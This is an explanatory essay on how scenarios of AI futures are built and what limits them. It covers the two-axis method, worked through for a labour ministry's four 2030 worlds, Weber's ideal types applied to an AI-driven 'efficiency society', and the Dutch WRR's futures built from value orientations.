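# How scenarios of AI futures are constructed, and what limits them

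## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a description of one possible future, or of a path that leads to it, and scenario writers usually present several together. Governments, companies and charities use them to plan for conditions they cannot confidently predict, such as the price of oil in fifteen years or the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on employment. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range attached. If a statistician gives a 70% chance that unemployment will stay below 6% in 2030, anyone can check the figure in 2030 and, over enough such forecasts, score her accuracy. Nobody can score a scenario this way, because its author does not claim that it will happen.

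Scenarios and forecasts often appear in the same document. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), a paper for company strategists, opens with a simple forecast that broad economic and technological trends will create around 170 million jobs by 2030 and displace about 92 million. It then presents four scenarios for the same year, all of which the Forum calls plausible. Unemployment spikes in one of them, while in another people work alongside AI systems and most industries change slowly.

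Scholars of the future have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, checked the complaint against more than 400 full and partial definitions and found it overdone. Most definitions share a core: a scenario concerns the future, refers to forces outside the organisation that commissions it, takes the form of a story, is possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of real alternatives. (They drew mainly on one school of scenario planning, so some of the agreement may be agreement within that school.)

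A driver is a factor that pushes events in some direction. Drivers of AI's future include computing power, copyright law and public trust. Some drivers are fairly predictable. For example, a labour ministry knows roughly how many people will reach retirement age by 2030, because they are all in or near their sixties now. A critical uncertainty is a driver that strongly affects the outcome but whose course is unknown, such as whether AI systems will be able to run a payroll department unsupervised.

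A value orientation is a settled view of what matters most that a person, party or society uses to rank its aims. A party that puts growth first might let an employer replace a call centre with software and tax the gains, while a party that puts secure employment first might require the employer to find the staff other work. A norm is a shared rule about what people or organisations ought to do, such as that an employer should tell applicants when software has screened them. Both parties could accept that rule for different reasons.

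### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what their user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target. Each type has two subtypes, which FoAM's *scenario methods*, a guide for workshop leaders, also lists. The examples below apply the subtypes to translation, a trade that AI has already changed.

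| Type | Subtype | A question about AI and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | How many translators will have work in 2030? |
| Predictive | What-if | How many, if the government taxes machine translation? |
| Explorative | External | What conditions could a translation agency face that it cannot influence? |
| Explorative | Strategic | What could follow if the agency stopped employing translators? |
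| Normative | Preserving | How can the courts keep qualified interpreters within the present system? |
| Normative | Transforming | What would have to change for every court to offer forty languages? |

The top row is contentious because it counts predictive work as a type of scenario. Börjeson and colleagues include it because many practitioners do, but they concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have refused to call such work a scenario. The narrower usage, which excludes predictive work, seems safer. If a document titled "AI scenario" gives a date with a probability, it contains a forecast, and readers should judge it as one.

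The term "normative" can also mislead. In this typology it means that the work begins from a target, and planners often reason backwards from that target to the present, a procedure known as backcasting. The other types also reflect values, because someone chose which futures were worth describing. In *An updated scenario typology*, Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) grant that one can justifiably call every scenario normative, since each consists of its developers' interpretations, values and interests.

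### From RAND to Global Business Network

In the 1950s, Kahn wrote out hypothetical paths into nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. In an account that Spaniol and Rowland pass on, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario", which Hollywood had by then dropped in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, name the French government as another early user in the 1950s.

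In the 1960s Kahn presented scenarios to companies, including the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, changed their purpose in the 1970s. He concluded that a scenario was useless unless it changed how managers saw their business, so his team wrote vivid alternative futures in which managers could rehearse their decisions. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide for charities, credits this work for Shell's anticipation of the Arab oil embargo and of the fall in oil prices in the 1980s. That claim warrants some caution because the guide came from Global Business Network, a consulting firm that sold scenario planning and whose founders included a former head of Shell's scenario team.

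Global Business Network, founded in 1987, turned scenario building into a fixed procedure and taught it in public courses. Its best-known product is the method of two crossed axes. Spaniol and Rowland report more than two dozen ways to build scenarios, citing *The current state of scenario development*, a catalogue by Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), but this one is easy to teach and needs little more than a wall and some paper. The firm closed in 2013, but the method is still used, recently for the World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs.

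### The two-axis method, worked through

Suppose the labour ministry of a mid-sized country that buys most of its AI from abroad wants to know how to prepare for AI by 2030. Scearce and Fulton divide scenario work into five phases: orient, explore, synthesise, act and monitor.

To orient itself, the ministry interviews its own officials and some outsiders. It might ask what they would most like to know about the coming years and what they regard as already settled. It then chooses a question and a date, such as what people who lose work to AI will need from the state between now and 2030. Most organisations look five to ten years ahead, but Scearce and Fulton advise a shorter span where technology moves fast, so 2030 is reasonable.

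In the exploring phase, the group lists drivers from the wider world first and leaves the ministry's own choices, such as its training budget, for later. It then ranks the drivers by importance to the question and by uncertainty. The scores below, from 1 to 5, are invented. A real group would argue over its scores, and Scearce and Fulton regard that argument as valuable in itself.

| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | Use in the exercise |
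|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI capability | 5 | 5 | Axis |
| International cooperation on AI | 4 | 5 | Axis |
| Speed at which employers adopt AI | 5 | 4 | Detail within each world |
| Public trust in AI | 3 | 4 | Detail within each world |
| State of the public finances | 4 | 3 | Detail within each world |
| Ageing of the workforce | 4 | 1 | The same in every world |
| Price of electricity | 2 | 3 | Dropped |

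Two drivers become axes, and the ends of each axis must be different enough for people to tell apart. At the fast end of the capability axis, AI systems in 2030 work without supervision and complete office projects that would take a skilled employee several weeks. At the slow end, they are modestly better than those of 2026, and someone still checks most of their longer work. At the cooperative end of the other axis, the main AI-producing states accept one another's safety tests and sell chips and models freely. At the rival end, they restrict sales of chips and models. Combining the ends of the two axes gives four scenarios.

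*Open Tide* combines fast progress with cooperation. An insurer can hand a month of claims to an AI system and get them back settled. The same systems go on sale everywhere at once, and employers buy them because their competitors have. Clerical jobs vanish in every region within about two years. Higher tax receipts let the government pay for generous support, but it has little time to organise it. Early signs would be governments agreeing to recognise each other's tests, and a fall in vacancies for junior office staff in several countries in the same quarter.

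In *Fenced Frontier*, progress is equally fast, but the leading states keep the best systems for themselves and their allies. The ministry's country gets last year's models. Its exporters lose orders to foreign firms with better tools, and people lose their jobs at companies that have automated almost nothing. Retraining them to use AI does little good. The ministry should watch for licensing requirements on access to models, a foreign supplier withdrawing its best product from the country, and redundancies concentrated in export industries.

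*Common Standards* describes a world of slow progress and cooperation. Most people keep their jobs, but the tasks within them change. Governments agree on certificates for new skills and on the records employers must keep when they use software to help choose whom to hire. The ministry's work on job descriptions, inspections and collective agreements is long and tedious. Signs of this scenario would include small gains between successive models on tests of office work, and steady employment while job advertisements change rapidly.

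*Patchwork* combines slow AI progress with rivalry between blocs. Companies that spent heavily on AI are disappointed by the results and cut staff to recover the money. Each bloc has its own rules, so multinational firms duplicate some offices and close others. The ministry faces a familiar kind of unemployment, caused by a bad investment cycle. The signs of this scenario would be large write-offs by AI companies and incompatible national rules.

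The ministry now asks what it would do in each world. Monthly vacancy figures by occupation would help in all four. A retraining scheme built around one foreign company's tools would suit *Open Tide* but could be useless in *Fenced Frontier*. Scearce and Fulton say a plan is very low in risk if it contains only measures that suit every scenario, and much riskier if it bets on one or two. They say most plans mix the two approaches. Measures that suit every scenario can also be too general to be useful. One of the "no-regret" strategies that the World Economic Forum drew from its four futures is "Start small, build fast, scale what works", which a company could have adopted without reading any scenario.

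Monitoring comes last, and organisations short of time sometimes skip it. It depends heavily on choosing signs that someone measures, as the Forum's paper shows. The paper's two axes are the pace of AI advancement and the readiness of the workforce, and it lists eight indicators. Most have a current value, such as 5% for unemployment and 23% for the share of businesses that are scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). The paper gives no value for AI literacy and related skills, the indicator closest to workforce readiness, because no authoritative global measure exists.

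### What the two axes leave out

In the ministry's table, cooperation and the speed of adoption have the same total score. Choosing cooperation as an axis was defensible, since officials already think about employers every day and seldom about export licences, but it determined which worlds the ministry considered. If the ministry had chosen adoption instead, one world would have been a country where AI can do the work but employers do not use it, which is unlike any of the four worlds above.

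Published exercises show the same dependence. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), published one month before the Forum's paper on jobs, also described 2030 in four scenarios, but its axes were geopolitical stability and technology adoption. Each choice of axes suits its topic, but someone who read only one paper would come away with a different idea of what is uncertain about 2030 than someone who read only the other. The workforce readiness axis would have a further drawback for a labour ministry. Training is partly the ministry's own job, so all four scenarios would partly describe its own success or failure, and it could not use them purely as outside conditions for testing a plan.

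Crossing two axes also implies that every combination is equally possible, but capability and cooperation may well affect each other. Rival states might speed up AI by investing heavily in it, or slow it down by cutting off each other's supply of chips. Depending on which effect is stronger, *Patchwork* or *Fenced Frontier* could be hard to bring about, and the matrix would not show this. The matrix also has no obvious place for a future in which progress is fast until 2028 and then stalls.

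Adding axes is a poor solution because each one doubles the number of scenarios, so three axes give eight and four give sixteen. Morphological analysis, which lists the combinations of many drivers and removes the impossible ones, is more systematic. Global Business Network knew of other approaches. A group can start from its "official future", the one its plans already assume, and ask how that could be wrong. It can also rehearse single shocks, or "wild cards", as a teaching hospital in Oregon did when it worked out how it would respond if the volcano Mount Hood erupted. Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a wiki page for facilitators, cautions more generally that the method tends to produce useful caricatures of the present more than radically imaginative futures.

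### Plausible, probable and "not a prediction"

A scenario is plausible if an informed reader can see how it would come about and knows of nothing that rules it out. A plausible scenario can still be improbable. *Fenced Frontier* requires at least five things to happen: capability advances quickly, the leading states ration access, the ministry's country is excluded, its exporters lose orders, and they respond by dismissing staff. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% a step, it is about 8%. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but cannot raise its probability.

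If the ministry sets one threshold between fast and slow and another between cooperation and rivalry, every possible 2030 falls into one of four boxes. Each box contains a great many possible futures, and the story written for it describes only one of them. The ministry could therefore reasonably think the fast-and-rival box quite likely but *Fenced Frontier*, the story in that box, unlikely.

Scearce and Fulton call scenarios "hypotheses, not predictions", and most practitioners would agree. But a scenario still makes claims about cause and effect, and these may be false. *Fenced Frontier*, for example, claims that if states rationed access to AI while its capabilities were advancing fast, exporters in excluded countries would lose orders and cut jobs. It does not predict that states will ration access. Economists can examine the causal claim today by looking at what happened to exporters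 when earlier technologies were restricted.

People can dispute the causal claims in a scenario without waiting to see whether its events happen. In 1991 a group of South African politicians, activists, unionists and business leaders wrote the four Mont Fleur scenarios about the end of apartheid. In one of them, *Icarus*, an African National Congress government crashes the economy through massive public spending. Readers could dispute the link between the spending and the crash before any election was held. The World Economic Forum's *Age of Displacement* has a longer causal chain, in which AI advances faster than workers can adapt, employers automate to make up for scarce talent, unemployment spikes and consumer confidence erodes. The Forum describes the direction in which its indicators change in each scenario as "illustrative", but whether employers who cannot find skilled staff automate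 faster is still a question of fact.

Van Notten and colleagues describe complex scenarios as webs of causally related variables. Readers can test only the causal links that the author explains, and many authors leave them unexplained. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about their methods or assumptions, and the methods varied enough that a company could choose scenarios that made it look good.

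## What did Weber mean by an ideal type, and can it describe a future?

The two-axis method starts with uncertain drivers. An author can also start with a single view of what matters and work out what a society would look like if people applied that view to everything. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the best-known account of how to build such a model, which he called an ideal type. He intended it for the study of history, where researchers can compare the model with records. A scenario set in 2040 has no records to compare with, so using ideal types for scenarios needs some justification.

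Weber (1904), in *"Objectivity" in Social Science*, explained the procedure to readers of a journal he had recently begun to edit with colleagues. The journal studied society mostly from an economic point of view, and Weber said the editors intended this one-sidedness. Any event, even a single sale, has endless details and causes, so every researcher selects some and ignores the rest, and someone who builds an ideal type does so openly.

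### How to build one: bureaucracy

To build an ideal type, a researcher chooses a viewpoint, picks out the features of reality that matter from that viewpoint, exaggerates them and combines them into a coherent model. She then compares real cases with the model to see how, and how much, they differ from it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why people can predict the decisions of a modern government office better than those of a medieval king. Real offices have some of the features that make decisions predictable, such as written rules in one ministry and entrance examinations in another. She imagines an office that has all of these features in their fullest form. The features must also support one another. An official who won his post by examination owes no patron a favour, so he can apply the rules to everyone alike, and written rules let his superior check that he did.

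Weber's own type of bureaucracy has this kind of coherence. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) summarise its core as a hierarchical, professional and disciplined body of public servants who follow rules, treat people impersonally and hold their posts on merit. The table compares some of these features with those of an invented town planning office.

| Feature | The pure type | The planning office |
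|---|---|---|
| Rules | Written rules fix what each official may decide | The rules omit garden studios, so two officials decide by habit |
| Hierarchy | Higher officials supervise lower ones | Staff ask an experienced clerk before they ask the manager |
| Impersonality | It makes no difference who applies | A local builder gets answers by telephone while others wait for a letter |
| Merit | Officials win posts by proven competence | The manager's nephew came for a summer and stayed |
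| Discipline | Officials carry out lawful instructions that they dislike | Staff quietly delay a supermarket that they oppose |

The researcher learns most from the right-hand column. The builder may fill in his forms so well that his cases take five minutes, or the manager may owe him money. The researcher can't tell which from the ideal type alone. But someone who had never imagined a strictly impersonal office might not have noticed that the telephone calls needed explaining.

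### Neither an average, a hypothesis nor a moral ideal

Weber used the medieval "city economy" as an example of a type that is not an average. A historian constructs this type, rather than averaging the economies of all the cities she has studied, and then examines how closely each city fits it. An average of ten planning offices would include a little favouritism and a little delay, so it would be useless for noticing either.

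An ideal type helps researchers form hypotheses that can turn out false, for instance that offices which recruit by examination do fewer favours for local builders. The type itself is not a hypothesis, because it contains no claim that any office works as it describes.

"Ideal" here means only logically pure, and Weber remarked that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. When Weber (1925) wrote in *Bureaucracy* that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", he meant that officials keep love, hatred and everything else that can't be calculated out of their work, but he was not recommending this. He knew how easily writers slip from this sense of "ideal" to the sense of something worth striving for. For example, a historian who tries to describe the essence of Christianity often describes what he values in it, and then judges Christians by that standard.

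Nobody can tell in advance whether an ideal type will be useful or just a game with concepts. Weber's only test was whether it helped to show how actual events are connected, what caused them and why they matter, so even a coherent type could be worthless.

Scenario handbooks use the term more loosely. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, sort techniques into three "ideal types": those that extend trends, those that combine factors systematically and those that rely on creative storytelling. Here the term describes methods, and the resulting scenarios do not necessarily follow one value to its conclusion.

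### A society in which efficiency decides

Weber was willing to apply his procedure to whole societies. He suggested that one could start from a type of craft production and describe a society in which craft principles govern every branch of economic and even intellectual life. One could also describe a capitalist culture governed by the investment of private capital. An author of AI scenarios can likewise describe a society governed by efficiency.

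Efficiency here means getting a result that meets a set standard at the lowest cost, counting time and the damage from errors as costs. For each task, whoever holds the budget compares a person, an AI system and a combination of the two, and chooses the cheapest. The elements of an ideal type must come from real life, and these do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber describes how he saw exact calculation, impersonal treatment and control spreading through the modern economy, law and administration.

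Jobs break up into tasks. A hotel group gives bookings, payroll and most complaints to AI systems. A receptionist keeps her job as long as the guests who return because of her spend enough to cover her wages. Software records what each hour of labour costs and brings in, so the group has little reason to hire anyone by the year. It buys cleaning and repairs by the task. The state supports people without work up to the point where further support would cost more than the illness and crime it would prevent.

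In the efficiency society, courts aim to settle disputes cheaply. An AI system decides a cleaner's claim for £400 in unpaid wages within minutes, using the hotel's payroll records and the location data from her phone. She gets no hearing, because testimony changes the result in too few cases like hers to justify the cost. Judges keep the unfamiliar disputes and the large ones, where an error would be expensive. Weber's bureaucracy is also impersonal, but it treats appeals differently. *Bureaucracy* describes a regulated way to appeal to a higher office, and a proper bureaucrat would honour that rule even if the appeal wasted money. In the efficiency society, people can appeal only while the errors that appeals correct cost more than the appeals themselves.

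Schools try to bring each pupil to a set standard as cheaply as possible. AI tutors do most of the teaching, and adults stay to keep young children safe and reluctant pupils working. Pupils leave as soon as they pass, even at fourteen. Schools stop teaching bookkeeping because hotels no longer need bookkeepers, and they keep teaching poetry if it raises reading scores.

Shared records connect these institutions. Collecting the same information twice is wasteful, so employers read school records and courts read employers' records. An error in a school's record of a twelve-year-old can then reach her employer and later a court. An author who had described work, courts and schools separately could easily have missed this.

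### Objective possibility

Like Weber's pure types, the efficiency society has never existed. A historian of bureaucracy can compare the model with thousands of actual offices, but a scenario author has only the present. A hotel that automates its bookings in 2026 is weak evidence about a whole society in 2040, so the scenario needs some other basis to distinguish it from a daydream.

Weber's answer for history was objective possibility, an idea he took from the physiologist Johannes von Kries. In a second essay he explained it with the Battle of Marathon, where the Athenians beat a Persian army in 490 BC. The historian Eduard Meyer held that a Persian victory could have led to a religious culture under priestly rule in Greece, in place of the free intellectual life that followed. Weber wrote that judging this claim requires knowledge of the facts at the time and of general rules about how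 people react to such situations. The facts were that the Greeks already had mysteries and oracles, and that the Persians used national religions to rule elsewhere. If the facts and the rules together would lead one to expect a priestly culture, that outcome was objectively possible.

Weber meant more by "possible" than people do in daily speech. Someone who says that a train has possibly passed the station already means that he does not know whether it has. Weber wanted positive grounds for calling a story possible, and would not have been satisfied that an informed reader knew of nothing to rule it out.

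For the cleaner's £400 claim, the relevant facts would be the length of the court queue, the cost of a hearing and the accuracy of AI systems in simple disputes. The relevant rules describe behaviour, for example that ministers with fixed budgets tend to accept cheaper procedures that few voters see. The author should state both, so that a reader who thinks ministers care more about avoiding press criticism than about saving money can see which rule they disagree with.

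Weber also thought that possibility comes in degrees. A loaded die favours one face however the player shakes it, and anyone can measure the advantage by throwing it often enough. History happens only once, so a historian has to imagine other conditions changing and ask whether the result would usually still follow. She can judge that conditions favour a result more or less strongly, but she cannot put a number on it. Meyer thought it did not matter who fired the two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, because any accident would have done the same. In Weber's terms, conditions in the city were an "adequate" cause of the revolution. An author can test the efficiency society in the same way. Conditions favour handing small claims to AI systems if this happens under governments of the left and the right, in booms and in slumps, but not if it depends on one gifted salesman.

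All this concerned the past, but Weber saw a close parallel with decisions about the future. He wrote that the historian repeats a calculation that someone like Bismarck made beforehand, when he weighed what each course of action would bring. A scenario author is in Bismarck's position, which is worse than the historian's because the historian knows how things turned out. The general rules are also less reliable for AI, since people learned them by watching how humans deal with one another.

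In a footnote Weber warned that attempts to say positively what would have happened can lead to "grotesque results". He usually asked the narrower question of whether events would have differed in some respect that matters. By that standard, the claim that cheap AI favours decisions without hearings is defensible, and the cleaner's telephone is an added detail that the claim doesn't need.

### A path from the present

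The efficiency society described so far is static, but a justice ministry would also want to know how a country might become one. Weber allowed for ideal types of development as well as of conditions, and his example was the change from a craft economy to capitalism. A theorist might conclude that in a strict craft society only rent from land could build up capital. From that premise, together with limited land, a growing population, an inflow of precious metals and more calculating habits of life, the theorist could derive a pure picture of the change.

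A court without hearings could come about even if nobody wanted one. The path could start in a country with long queues and a fixed budget for judges. People begin to draft their claims with AI, and the number of claims doubles. The ministry lets an AI system propose decisions in small cases, and either side may refuse and wait for a judge. Few refuse, because the wait is fourteen months. The ministry takes this as consent, makes the proposals binding and stops replacing judges who retire. Ten years later, few lawyers have any experience of hearing small claims, and going back would cost more than carrying on.

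Weber thought such sequences useful but dangerous, because writers confuse them with history and the steps then seem as necessary as a law. He regarded Marx's laws of development as ideal types that were uniquely valuable for assessing reality but pernicious once people took them for real forces. The same caution applies to a sentence like "efficiency drives courts to automate", because people, not efficiency, make that decision. A minister makes the proposals binding, and she could have hired more judges, or a constitutional court could have stopped her. The author leaves these events out on purpose to keep the logic clear, so the path doesn't show how likely a country is to follow it to the end.

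### How much the viewpoint decides

An author who starts from the premise that institutions act efficiently will conclude that AI systems replace judges wherever they are cheaper. Much of this conclusion restates the premise, although it looks like a discovery.

What counts as efficient also depends on the goal and the time period chosen. The courts above had to produce settled disputes. If they had to produce settlements that people obey without bailiffs, and people comply more readily after a hearing, then the efficient court may be one that keeps its hearings and judges. The hotel group's decisions depend on the period over which it counts costs. Training no junior managers saves money in the first year but may be ruinous over twenty. Weber wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that what is rational from one point of view may well be irrational from another.

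Weber thought researchers could not avoid having a viewpoint and could only declare it, to their readers and to themselves. In describing the efficiency society, the author would have to say at the outset what each institution produces, how she measures it and over how many years she counts the costs.

It also helps to construct opposed types. Weber contrasted the craft system with the capitalist one, and he was certain that people could draw a great many different pictures of capitalist culture alone. Dutch government studies of the 1980s and the American writer Peter Frase later set several types of future side by side. An opposite to the efficiency society could be one in which a named person must answer for every decision that seriously affects someone. In that society the cleaner gets her hearing, though she may wait two years for it. A manager at the hotel group must sign and defend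 each dismissal, so the group hires more cautiously. A teacher decides whether the fourteen-year-old may leave school.

Both societies would use AI to search court files and translate letters, so that result does not depend on which value the author prefers. They differ over the hearing, even though they have the same technology.

Real societies will mix these principles, and Weber, like the sociologist Daniel Bell after him, thought that different parts of modern life follow different values. But a point halfway between two types is not truer because it is in the middle. In the opening part of the 1904 essay, which another translation titles *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber wrote that the middle course is not scientifically truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the most extreme party ideals. Research can show how pursuing an aim would harm other values, and whether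 a person's aims contradict one another. For example, it can show that hearings for everyone mean a two-year queue, but voters still have to decide whether a hearing is worth the wait.

### Comparing the type with later events

As the years pass, the author gets the real cases she lacked when writing the scenario. Suppose that by 2036 AI systems can decide small claims cheaply and accurately, but courts still hold hearings. Weber considered the equivalent result for the Middle Ages. He argued that if a theorist had correctly constructed the path from craft to capitalism but events took another course, this would prove that medieval society was in some respects not strictly a craft society. The type would have served its purpose by directing attention to whatever else shaped events.

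This is reasonable, but it can become an excuse. An author could explain every failure by saying that society turned out not to be purely efficient, and then no event would count against her model. She has to find out why the courts kept their hearings. If parliament knew the cost and accepted it because members believed that people have a right to be heard, the model still holds, and the amount spent on hearings gives a rough measure of how far the country departs from it. But if the ministry tried to save money and found that people who had no hearing appealed three times as often, the model was wrong about courts, because officials who cared only about cost would also have kept the hearings.

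## How are futures built from value orientations?

In 1980 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, from its Dutch initials) studied the country's future using ideal types, which Weber had built to study history. The council is an advisory body with a legal duty to inform the government about long-term developments. It turned to ideal types after it was dissatisfied with an earlier survey that aimed to be objective.

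### The trouble with an objective survey

The WRR describes its earlier survey, *The Next Twenty-Five Years* (1977), as a coherent picture of the long term, drawn by extending widely acknowledged trends in sixteen sectors. According to *Government and Future Research* (1989), in which the WRR looks back on its own surveys, one of the survey's two variants assumed that the economy would keep growing by 3% a year and the other assumed that growth would fall towards zero.

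The committee behind the survey wanted to avoid value judgements but had to make them anyway. The WRR's *A Policy-Oriented Survey of the Future* (1981), the English version of a report published in Dutch in 1980, lists some of them. The committee assumed that there would be no sudden energy crisis or major unemployment, because either would have dominated the picture. It also assumed that values and norms would not change quickly, and where it was unsure, it let existing institutions carry on. Each assumption looks cautious, but together, at least in the high-growth variant, they imply a country of individualists and materialists who trust science to solve their problems and believe that social progress needs economic growth. People in the low-growth variant seemed less materialistic. The committee did not explain which political forces would support either variant.

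Some of the choices looked purely technical but involved values. In *A Policy-Oriented Survey of the Future* (1983), the second part of the new project, the WRR mentions the selection of fields, the selection of experts and the removal of inconsistencies. If the transport expert forecasts more cars than the energy expert's forecast of petrol supply can fuel, for example, someone has to lower the first forecast or raise the second, and motorists and conservationists will care which one is changed.

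Readers mostly missed these choices. The survey led to many conferences, and institutions used its tables heavily, but the Council found hardly any discussion of whether these futures were desirable, or for whom. It concluded that the survey had, if anything, discouraged debate about policy.

The assumption about unemployment also did not hold. At the end of 1977 the Council noted that people had considered 80,000 unemployed high ten years earlier, and that the country now seemed likely to miss even a target of 150,000. At the time of the later review, 665,000 people were unemployed.

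The Council decided to describe several futures, each following from values that already had support in Dutch politics. It did not describe the future it wanted, because it thought this was not its job.

### Six views of society

The WRR could not build a consistent future on any political party's programme, although the parties were the obvious source of those values. It had already analysed their manifestos and found that they largely agreed about abstract values and disagreed about what to do. It had also found wide disagreement within each party. A party can promise both lower taxes and more hospitals, and may need both promises to keep its members together. The WRR thought that having to be consistent would break up many political groups. It would also have had to be selective, and people could then rightly have accused it of taking sides.

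It therefore constructed six "characteristic views" as ideal types by combining two distinctions. The first is about the source of human action. Liberals start from the individual will, so they believe freedom already exists and society should leave it alone. Socialists think social structures, especially the economy, largely determine what people do, so people have to create freedom by acting together. The denominational view, rooted in the Dutch churches, holds that life has a purpose beyond this world and that freedom is a gift, which people easily abuse.

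The second distinction concerns which problems people notice and where they look for solutions. People with a technocratic outlook trust technology, planning and management from above, and distrust attempts to solve problems by changing social life. People with a sociocratic outlook trust people to steer one another as equals, and distrust large technical projects. In the Council's example of an energy shortage, each group regards the other's solution as a problem. Technocrats would build nuclear power stations under expert supervision and don't believe that people will save energy voluntarily, while sociocrats rely on saving energy and don't believe the experts.

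| Philosophy | Technocratic form | Sociocratic form |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Protect free competition, because rival inventions widen people's choices | Give employees, consumers and local government a say in what companies produce |
| Socialist | Let an elected government plan the economy and spread power, knowledge and income | Support cooperatives and local initiatives, and accept conflict with the authorities |
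| Denominational | Let employers, workers and other groups settle their conflicts in joint bodies | Change attitudes first, produce on a smaller scale and accept less prosperity |

People may also trust both kinds of initiative, or neither. The Council described these positions but did not build futures from them. It argued that people who trust both expect solutions to emerge as problems arise, and so feel little need for a picture of the future to guide them. People who trust neither resist change or expect no initiative to help. Setting these positions aside is a sensible simplification, but it excludes pragmatists and the deeply pessimistic, and there may have been many of each.

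The Council considered other options for the second distinction, and said that little favoured the one it chose except that it had proved useful so far. The choice matters as much as the labour ministry's choice of axes. If the Council had instead separated people who want economic growth from people who don't, its six societies would have been different.

### The values in Interfutures

Such abstract views can easily turn into six timeless utopias. To prevent this, the Council developed each view as a response to a detailed scenario. The scenario came from Interfutures, a 1979 study of the world economy by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich market economies.

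The Interfutures team built six scenarios by combining assumptions about relations among rich countries, relations between rich and poor countries, and developments within rich countries. In scenario A, trade stays open, ties with poorer countries grow closer, and people continue to put economic growth first, as most had since the war. The team wrote that the order of the scenarios implied no value judgement. The WRR disagreed, and its reasoning provides a method that also works on other scenarios.

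The Council first looked at the team's six guidelines. The first told governments to restore economic growth and acknowledge it as a legitimate goal, which fits scenario A much better than the rest. The Council then looked at the team's wording, which described moves towards protectionism and fragmentation as "disquieting" or "far from satisfactory". The most revealing evidence was how the scenarios came about. Scenario A followed from a coherent set of aims, while in most of the others something went wrong, such as social groups quarrelling over income or countries closing their markets. The Council compared these futures to "deviant behaviour" because they had no logic of their own. The "new growth" scenario was a possible exception, but the team had developed it too little to make it a real alternative.

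Interfutures also described a possible future in which rapid changes in people's values, especially about work and consumption, led to low growth. Someone who would gladly earn less in exchange for a shorter working week might see nothing wrong with that.

The team was not predicting scenario A. It was gloomy about its chances and admitted that moderate growth was plausible. A scenario can therefore express a preference even when its authors doubt that it will happen.

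The Council then worked out scenario A for the Netherlands as explicitly as it could. Its additions, made in the spirit of the original, show what Dutch voters would have to accept in return for economic growth. National income would more than double by 2000. For this, the share going to interest and profit would have to rise from an eighth to a quarter, and for a while wages would have to grow more slowly than productivity. "Groundless" opposition to nuclear power would subside. The country would spend about 1.5% of its income on fighting pollution, but would not protect plants and animals for their own sake, so some species would continue to die out. Parliament would have less say in government.

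To show that the example mattered, the Council compared it with the statements from six summits of Western leaders between 1975 and 1980. The leaders wanted much the same things as the example described, and changes of government had hardly altered their statements. Powerful people were therefore trying to bring about something like scenario A, however likely or unlikely it was.

In January 1981 the WRR invited reactions at a symposium in The Hague, which about five hundred people attended. According to the WRR's later review, reactions to the scenario were mostly negative, and many people asked for alternatives. Yet the high-growth variant of 1977, which closely resembled the scenario, had caused comparatively little debate. The WRR suggested that people argue more readily about goals than about what looks like fact.

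This is probably right, but the comparison is a weak test. The second time, the Council asked for objections and deliberately presented the scenario in its most vulnerable form. The Netherlands had also changed between 1977 and 1981. In a fair test, two similar groups would have read the same text in the same month, with one told it was a forecast and the other told it was an aim.

### Two views of unemployment

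After the symposium the Council revised the six views. In its 1983 report, "technocratic" meant solving problems through the state, and "sociocratic" meant solving them through the institutions of society. "Denominational" became "Christian Democratic". The liberal views changed most. The 1980 report used "sociocratic liberal" for people who wanted employees and consumers to share in companies' decisions, while the 1983 report used it for people who mainly wanted the state to withdraw and markets to work freely.

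The final report applied the views to seven policy areas, from culture to foreign policy. For each area, it listed current issues, described how supporters of each view would judge them, and worked out policies and their results. The table shows these steps for two of the views, using unemployment as the example. It is based on the WRR's account of the views, with further details from *Toekomstverkenning* (Van Zweeden, 1983), a review of the report in a Dutch economics journal.

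| Step | Technocratic-socialist | Sociocratic-liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | The economic order limits people's freedom, so government must help create it | People are already free, and government should interfere as little as possible |
| Choice of problem | Mass unemployment, while many social needs go unmet | An overgrown state and a rigid labour market |
| Preferred solution | Shorter working hours for everyone, controls on incomes and more spending on shared needs | A guaranteed minimum income, no minimum wage and private insurance for anything more |
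| Consequence | Work for more people, but slower growth in household spending | A wider variety of jobs and hours, with little security above the minimum |

Suppose a welder loses his job at a Rotterdam shipyard in 1984. In the technocratic-socialist society, he has both a right to work and a duty to take it. Other people work fewer hours, which leaves some for him, and the government directs part of national spending to needs such as health care. If he finds no job, he receives a benefit, but only while he remains willing to work. Households pay for all this through slower growth in their own spending. According to Van Zweeden, production grows by an estimated 3% a year, while consumption grows 1.5 to 2 percentage points more slowly, or about 1% to 1.5% a year.

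In the sociocratic-liberal society, the tax office raises the welder's income to the minimum through a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes instead of taxing them. With no minimum wage, he could take a badly paid job for ten hours a week and still get by. If he wants more than the minimum while he is out of work, he needs to have bought insurance beforehand. Unemployment is officially no longer a problem, and nobody registers him as unemployed because registration no longer serves a purpose.

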